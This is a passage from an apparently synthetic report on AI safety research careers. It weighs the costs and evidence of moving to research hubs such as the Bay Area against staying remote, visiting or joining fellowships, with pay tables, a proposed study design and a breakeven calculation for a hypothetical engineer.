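The other four eventually joined organisations based in hubs. These five cases can't show how common that is among successful remote newcomers, because Arb chose people who illustrated the camp's best or most typical results, and someone who joins Anthropic is easier to notice than someone who does good work at a university in Poland. Arb found that 48 of the 101 people it tracked had published something on AI or AI safety, but did not report where they lived.

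### Careers outside the main hubs

Researchers who never moved to a hub are hard to identify because an employer's address doesn't show where its staff live. Murphy, for example, lists a research post at UC Berkeley and a seat on the board of AI Governance & Safety Canada, so he could live in either country. The following cases are better documented, but few of the people in them are known never to have lived in a hub.

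David Krueger's professorship in Montreal shows that a researcher can hold a senior post outside a hub, but it doesn't show that he built his reputation there. The position also gives him students and a salary, which an independent researcher can't count on.

Leech's PhD in Bristol is a more modest example. A doctoral student can publish, supervise junior researchers and start an organisation without working in a hub, although Bristol is close enough to London for regular visits.

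The researcher who writes as RogerDearnaley works independently at Meridian in Cambridge, England, one of the field's minor centres. He was previously an AI engineer, which may have made independent work easier to afford. He has written about alignment on LessWrong for four years and has kept learning through established programmes, taking part in MATS in summer 2025 and the PIBBSS research fellowship a year later.

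A computer scientist trained at Stellenbosch University in South Africa started in AI safety with less help from a nearby community. He took BlueDot's alignment course from September 2024 and attended a week-long career programme in South Africa that November. Between January and March 2025, he helped build tests of AI agents for a UK AI Security Institute bounty programme, and then began a project on early signs of dangerous abilities in agents. Six months after starting the course, he had work to show an employer, but it was too early to tell whether he would find a lasting job or influence other researchers.

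The researcher rmoehn stayed in Kagoshima and left the field when his money ran out. He belongs in any comparison because a list of people still working in AI safety would omit him, no matter how much distance affected his career.

These examples suggest that researchers who never move to a hub do better if they have a university post, savings or a place on a programme. All three also help researchers in hubs, so the examples can't show how much harder distance made their careers.

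Influence is even harder to trace to a location. The database AI Watch lists "learning-theoretic AI alignment" under Vanessa Kosoy's name alone, alongside research agendas from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The entry shows that one person can become known for a research direction without a large team, but it doesn't include where she lives, and independent researchers don't necessarily work remotely. A better test would be to ask other researchers whether her work changed what they did, and whether they had met her before they read it.

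### Pay, insecurity and leaving the field

In early 2024, Arb estimated that junior independent researchers earned about $60,000 a year, while technical staff at private organisations earned $200,000 to $300,000, excluding any shares. Researchers in hubs are more likely to have access to the higher-paid jobs, but they pay more for housing.

The table below uses the living costs from the earlier grant budgets and the lowest salary FAR.AI advertised for research scientists, $120,000. The assumed tax rates are 20% and 25% for the independent researchers and 30% and 35% for the employees, whose employers pay for their health insurance.

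| Situation | Pay | Left after tax and living costs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, cheap city | $60,000 | $28,800 |
| Independent, Bay Area | $60,000 | −$15,000 |
| Remote employee, cheap city | $120,000 | $66,000 |
| Employee, Bay Area | $200,000 | $76,000 |

On these figures, finding an employer makes more difference than moving. A remote employee in a cheap city is nearly as well off as the employee in Berkeley, despite earning $80,000 less. The independent researcher in Berkeley can't cover a year's costs. But few employers offer remote research jobs, so most people won't have the option in the third row.

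Job security may matter as much as income. One MATS alumnus had applied for years to AI safety jobs that fit their constraints and had found short-term grants too stressful. Another was doing postdoctoral research on other subjects and thinking about alignment in their spare time. A third said MATS had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community, though they wondered whether that was useful to learn.

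All three had been through a selective programme, so lack of access to a hub isn't the only reason people leave. The first might have done better if more remote jobs had been available, but they didn't say in their reply what the constraints were.

AI Safety Camp's survey found fewer people who had left. Of the 24 who replied, 17 worked in AI safety or had side projects in it, one had left and one still hoped to enter. That is encouraging, but the 17 includes side projects as well as jobs, and people who had lost interest had little reason to reply. Arb named "learning why some participants didn't transition" as a subject for further research.

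Hiring standards also affect who leaves the field. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that highly selective hiring was keeping promising people out. It also found that AI was raising the standard by automating some of the work. Someone who gives up after 30 rejections may therefore be a capable researcher, wherever they live.

### A study that could measure the effect of moving

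A useful study would start with people who all lived away from a hub when they applied to AI safety programmes in 2023 and 2024. It should include rejected applicants and people who have since left the field. Researchers would record what each person did in the following year and divide them into four groups:

| | Had an offer of a job or fellowship | Had no offer |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to a hub | Moved for a position | Moved to look for one |
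| Stayed away | Took a remote position | Continued without one |

Studies should compare people who moved for a job with those who took a similar job remotely, because the job itself will help both groups. They should separately compare people who moved without an offer with those who stayed without one. Combining the two comparisons would make the benefits of having a job look like benefits of living in a hub.

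The researchers would then match people on application scores, earlier publications, years of experience and research area. They should also match on nationality, savings and whether people cared for children or relatives, because these affect how much risk a person can take.

The study should keep people in their original group even if they move later. Otherwise the most successful remote researchers would be counted in the hub group once they moved for a good job. The study could report these moves separately, since a remote start that leads to a hub job is a good result for some people.

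The study should measure all five outcomes in the earlier table one, three and five years after the grouping year ends. Two assistants could judge whether each person still works in the field, using records with locations removed. To measure influence, 200 researchers, half of them outside hubs, could each name five pieces of work that had changed their plans. Surveying only people in Berkeley would favour work they had heard about in casual conversation.

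The study would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 80% staying in the field, and about 350 in each group to detect a difference between 60% and 70%. Two hours of research on each person, at $40 an hour, would cost about $26,000 for four groups of 80 and $112,000 for four groups of 350. No single programme is likely to have enough suitable applicants, so several would have to share records, with the applicants' consent.

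Even after matching, people who move may be more ambitious than those who stay, or have private encouragement from an employer. Some people receive an offer in a hub but are refused a visa. Comparing them with people from the same country who got one would reduce the effect of ambition, although the reason for a refusal might also affect later jobs.

A lottery would give a clearer answer. A funder could find 160 capable people who are willing to move, offer a random half six months in a hub, and fund the rest to work from home for the same period. Both groups would get enough money to cover local costs and the same number of hours with a remote adviser. This design would avoid one objection to choosing MATS fellows at random, which is that mentors would be forced to accept them. The result would apply only to people willing to move, and six months might be too short to get the full benefit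 of a hub.

Two smaller checks could begin now. MATS could look up what all 36 people from its 2024 extension are doing and report the results by location. The two larger groups have only 16 people each, so this would reliably detect only a difference of around 45 percentage points or larger, but MATS could include later extensions to detect smaller ones. Clay could add past and present locations to his 647 profiles, since many people list a city beside each job. At ten minutes a profile, that would take about 108 hours.

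## Deciding whether to move, visit or stay

People far from a hub have to decide where to live even though nobody has measured how moving affects a researcher's career. Most published arguments about moving come from the effective altruism and rationalist communities and are about the San Francisco Bay Area.

### The case for moving

*The SF Bay Area*, a LessWrong post, describes moving to the area as "one of the best things a person can do" to reduce risks to humanity's survival, partly because of the organisations people can work for there.

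Luise, a community organiser, gave more detailed reasons in *What's the theory of change of "Come to the bay over the summer!"?* (2022). She had planned to become an alignment researcher without realising how much research groups disagreed about the basic problem. She could easily have spent months on one group's approach before deciding it was hopeless. In her experience, people in a hub learn about such disagreements sooner and hear about more grants, fellowships and jobs. Strangers she met in a Berkeley office trusted her more quickly because someone had already let her in. She guessed that people who stayed home and talked to visitors from the Bay Area would get less than half the benefit.

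Some opportunities come from unplanned meetings. *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020) dates from when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was considering leaving Berkeley. Its author worked there but wanted the community to stay. Oliver Habryka thought he probably wouldn't have relaunched LessWrong if he hadn't known one of his collaborators socially. He and the author had each worked at four organisations in the community, which would be difficult in a city with only one. People can also leave a bad job more easily if they don't have to leave their friends.

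Someone who returned to Melbourne after four years in London suspected their impact had fallen a lot, even though they still went to one or two conferences a year. They missed casual conversations and found it hard to arrange calls across time zones. Much of that loss may come from living in Australia, so a researcher two hours from London should expect to lose less.

### The case for staying

*most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas*, a forum post from July 2026, argues that many people in effective altruism ("EAs") would do more good somewhere cheaper. Its author lives in Sheffield, in northern England, and bought a one-bedroom flat there for £70,000. Housing in London would cost three to six times as much. The money saved lets people start an organisation that might fail, or spend longer looking for the right job.

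The author thinks people overestimate the benefits of living in a hub, especially after the first one to three months. Many of the author's friends in hubs work from home most days and attend at most two events a month. One reader replied that this still adds up to 10 to 20 events a year, which is a lot. The author accepts that a hub may be worth the money for people early in their careers, people whose team works there, and some AI safety researchers who need to hear local rumours quickly.

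Another reader argued that people can save at most what they now spend, but could increase their earnings or impact tenfold in the right city. This is a good argument only if the tenfold increase is likely, and the reader gave no evidence that it is.

The extra cost also depends on how people live. One person who slept in a very cheap shared flat and ate a lot of beans spent about $1,100 a month more in San Francisco than in a cheaper European city, and over half of that went on an office membership. A couple with children can't live that cheaply.

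Critics of Luise's post worried that if people find jobs by meeting the right person in Berkeley, those who support a family, have no savings or dislike parties start at a disadvantage. One commenter compared parts of her advice to a guide to social climbing, and warned that getting to know people takes time away from learning mathematics. Another had gained a good understanding of alignment research in eight months, mostly online, and got a meeting with a well-known researcher by emailing him.

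Concentration could also encourage the groupthink mentioned earlier. Luise shared this concern but wasn't sure that the Bay Area was worse than other places.

### What visitors said afterwards

In June 2023 Luise added a correction to her post, saying that she still thought the Bay Area was great but had been overconfident. Her good experience had depended on what she did each day, which offices she could use and her outgoing personality. She had since learned that many people got much less out of a visit, and that perhaps as many disliked the Bay Area as liked it. Some found the people too alike or too extreme in their views, and others disliked the shortage of women. She also thought she should have compared it with Oxford, London and Cambridge, which she now considered good alternatives.

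A member of the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, writing in a personal capacity, had already warned readers of the original post not to expect a mentor, a desk or a ready-made group of friends. Well-known researchers have only so many free hours, so each extra visitor leaves less time for the others. Work, housing and relationships also overlap in Berkeley, which means that a break-up or a quarrel with a flatmate can affect someone's job. She advised visitors to:

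- decide beforehand what would count as a successful trip
- arrive with a project, because that will probably do more for them than just meeting people
- keep track of which opinions they have thought through and which they have merely heard
- stay in touch with friends and family elsewhere

In a survey of people who spent the summer of 2022 in Berkeley, ES (2022) and a colleague, who had helped with parts of the programme, asked what had gone well and badly. On average, visitors rated their likelihood of recommending such a summer to someone in a similar situation at 7.85 out of 10. Those who came to study or work independently gave 8, about the same as those with a job or formal programme. About 5 of the 53 respondents thought the trip had not been worth it. Visitors most valued the friends and professional contacts they made, and the contacts were especially useful to people interested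 in AI safety.

Visitors complained mainly about access. They felt divided into those who could use the best offices and those who couldn't, and many had expected help with housing or a desk that nobody had promised them. Most survey respondents enjoyed the summer and made contacts, but the survey didn't compare their later careers with those of similar people who stayed at home.

### Building hubs elsewhere

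A third group favours opening new hubs where researchers already live. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues that settled mid-career professionals often can't move, however much they care about the work. A local office could help them change careers and give founders somewhere to start new organisations. More hubs might also make the field's thinking more varied. The British and Bay Area communities already have different priorities, and the post argues that debate between them improves the work of both.

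The same post lists four objections:

- The people able to set up a good hub could be doing other valuable work.
- A city needs researchers to justify an office, but may need an office to attract researchers.
- Offices are expensive.
- New hubs may weaken existing ones by drawing people away from them.

Organisers can reduce the second problem by testing demand before they sign a lease. *Interested in working from a new Boston AI safety hub*, for example, asked people to register their interest. Trajectory Labs has attracted users to the Toronto office it opened in January 2025 with money from Open Philanthropy, and more than 30 people have round-the-clock access.

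*AI Safety Hub Free Agency* proposes sending experienced founders to cities such as Seoul or Kyiv for three to six months. Each founder would set up a hub with a salaried local leader, who would own the project, and would keep advising that leader after leaving. The author, who comes from abroad, founded Lisbon's hub with local help and found plenty of people there who had been waiting for something to join. Another outsider founded Singapore's hub. A sceptical reader replied that a hub depends on local knowledge and contacts, and that existing support organisations could advise local founders without sending anyone. The author admits that able local leaders may later leave for London or San Francisco.

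The worry that new offices will weaken existing hubs applies only to people who would otherwise have moved to a hub. Few people seem willing to leave a hub for an unfamiliar place. *Location Discussion Takeaways* reports that its writer and some housemates went through everyone they knew in the community and could think of only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. New offices are therefore likely to do best where they serve researchers who already live nearby. A funder could check whether an office is drawing people away from hubs by asking each new member whether they would otherwise have moved to one.

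### Conferences, visits and residencies

People who don't want to move permanently have several other options.

| Option | Length | What the host provides |
|---|---|---|
| EA Global conference | 3 days | Travel support for some people who couldn't otherwise come |
| Visit to FAR.Labs, Berkeley | Up to 4 weeks | Free desk |
| Constellation visiting fellowship, Berkeley | 3–6 months | Housing, travel, office and weekday meals, but no stipend |
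| CEEALAR residency, Blackpool | Up to 12 months with extensions | Depends on the grant |
| Astra Fellowship, Berkeley | Several months | $8,400 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for computing power in empirical research |
| OpenAI safety fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Stipend, computing power, mentor, and a desk in Berkeley if wanted |
| Regional office, such as Toronto's | Ongoing | Desk and colleagues |

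**Conferences** are the cheapest way to meet many people at once. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) reports that 1,596 people came to that year's event, which covered several causes besides AI. The event cost the organisers about $850 per person, net of income. The 523 people who answered the feedback survey rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.07 out of 10 on average. Effective Altruism's *Upcoming conferences* lists EA Global events in New York on 16–18 October 2026, in San Francisco on 19–21 March 2027 and in London on 28–30 May 2027. The organisation also lists smaller regional conferences, including 2026 events in India, Singapore and Australasia.

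People may rate a conference highly without doing anything differently afterwards. *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* compared people who went to a regional conference in Australia in 2023 with people on a mailing list who didn't. Six months later, it found no significant effect on attitudes or behaviour. But the final comparison had only about 40 people in each group, which gave it roughly a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size that appeared in the data. An 80% chance would require about 200 in each group. The organisers replied that most of the value comes from a few people who find a job or a collaborator, which the survey wasn't designed to measure. Two readers thought their first conference had mattered far more than later ones, so a newcomer probably has more reason to travel than someone who has already been to several.

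A good conference can also mislead people about what living in the host city would be like. *Do you love Berkeley or do you just love Lighthaven* describes people who had a wonderful weekend at Lighthaven, a Berkeley conference venue, and then moved to the city. They found that many of their new friends lived in Austin, Seattle or New York, and that dinner was no longer provided. The author advises people to ask where those they enjoyed talking to live, which in the author's own case was Boston.

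A month's visit is long enough to see what ordinary weeks are like. FAR.AI's Berkeley office, FAR.Labs, hosts visitors for up to four weeks without charge, according to FAR.AI's *Programs*. Mox, a shared office in San Francisco, gives visiting staff of its partner organisations full membership while they are in town. A remote employee could ask their employer to become a partner.

Longer stays usually have stricter conditions. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* is for people who already work full-time on AI safety or something close to it. Fellows should expect to be in the office at least three days a week, and can stay for no more than six months in any two years. The fellowship suits a remote researcher with a salary or grant better than someone still trying to enter the field. Most CEEALAR residents come to Britain without a visa or on a visitor visa, so CEEALAR may be open to people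 who can't get permission to work in a hub.

A paid fellowship lets people live in a hub for a few months and then go home with contacts and finished work. OpenAI's current fellowship, which ends on 5 February 2027, also allows fellows to work remotely throughout.

### An engineer's decision

An engineer in a cheap American city earns $120,000 a year and wants to work on AI safety. They could quit, move to the Bay Area and spend six months looking for a job there, or keep their current job and apply from home. At the tax rates and living costs used in the earlier budgets, they take home $7,000 a month and spend $1,500.

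| Cost of six months in the Bay Area | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lost pay after tax (6 × $7,000) | $42,000 |
| Extra living costs and health insurance (6 × $3,500) | $21,000 |
| Travel, removals and setting up a flat | $6,000 |
| Total | $69,000 |

The engineer then has to decide what a suitable post is worth to them. A Bay Area post paying $200,000 would leave them with about $10,000 a year more than their present job after tax and living costs. If they would also be willing to give up $40,000 a year to do work they consider more important, the post is worth $50,000 a year to them, or $150,000 over three years.

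The move breaks even when the increase in the chance of getting a post, multiplied by the value of the post, equals the cost:

required increase = $69,000 ÷ $150,000 = 46 percentage points

If the engineer has a 10% chance of finding a suitable post from home, moving would have to raise it to 56%, or higher if they can't get their old job back. With three months without pay after an unsuccessful search, moving would have to raise the chance to about 61%.

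The table below shows how the required increase changes with the cost and the value of the post. The fellowship row assumes six months at Astra's stipend. The family row adds $3,000 a month for living costs, $4,000 a month for a partner's lost pay and $6,000 for a bigger move. The living costs could easily be higher. Expat US's *City focus San Francisco* puts family housing at $4,900 a month or more, though the company advises people on relocation and may have high-spending clients in mind.

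| Choice | Cost | Post worth $50,000 | Post worth $150,000 | Post worth $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | $1,500 | 3 points | 1 point | 0.3 points |
| One-month visit on unpaid leave | $12,000 | 24 points | 8 points | 2 points |
| Six months on a fellowship | $31,200 | 62 points | 21 points | 6 points |
| Three months without pay | $37,500 | 75 points | 25 points | 8 points |
| Six months without pay | $69,000 | Never worth it | 46 points | 14 points |
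| Six months without pay, with a family | $117,000 | Never worth it | 78 points | 23 points |

The engineer can estimate the cost fairly well by looking up rents and asking about unpaid leave. The value of the post is a personal judgement, and people who think AI could soon cause a catastrophe may put it far above $500,000. But they should count only what they would add beyond the person the employer would otherwise have hired.

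There is no good estimate of how much moving changes the chance of getting a job. A commenter on Luise's post suggested that a motivated person early in their career might have a 60% chance of finding a desirable full-time job within a month of moving, but called this a wild guess. Even if that guess were right for this engineer, a rise from 10% to 60% would barely cover the cost, and would fall just short if they then had trouble finding work at home. The commenter's main point was that a 40% chance of failure is frightening for someone without savings. Another reader replied that funders would cover this risk for promising people, so the engineer should ask for that money before giving notice.

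More than half of the AI safety roles that 80,000 Hours listed in 2023 were in San Francisco, but this doesn't show that moving there before getting an offer is worthwhile, because people can apply from anywhere if they are willing to move once they have one. Moving first helps only if employers are more likely to hire people who already live there. If the engineer waited for an offer, they would spend about $6,000 to take up a post worth $150,000, and would lose little or no pay.

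This engineer should therefore keep the job, tell employers they are willing to relocate, and spend a month in Berkeley once they have some work to show and several people to meet. To be worthwhile, the visit needs to raise their chances by only 8 percentage points, compared with 46 for the move. Before booking, they could decide what would justify a longer stay, such as a paid trial or a place on a fellowship. Someone without the right to work in the United States has even more reason to wait for an offer, because they will probably need an employer to sponsor their visa.
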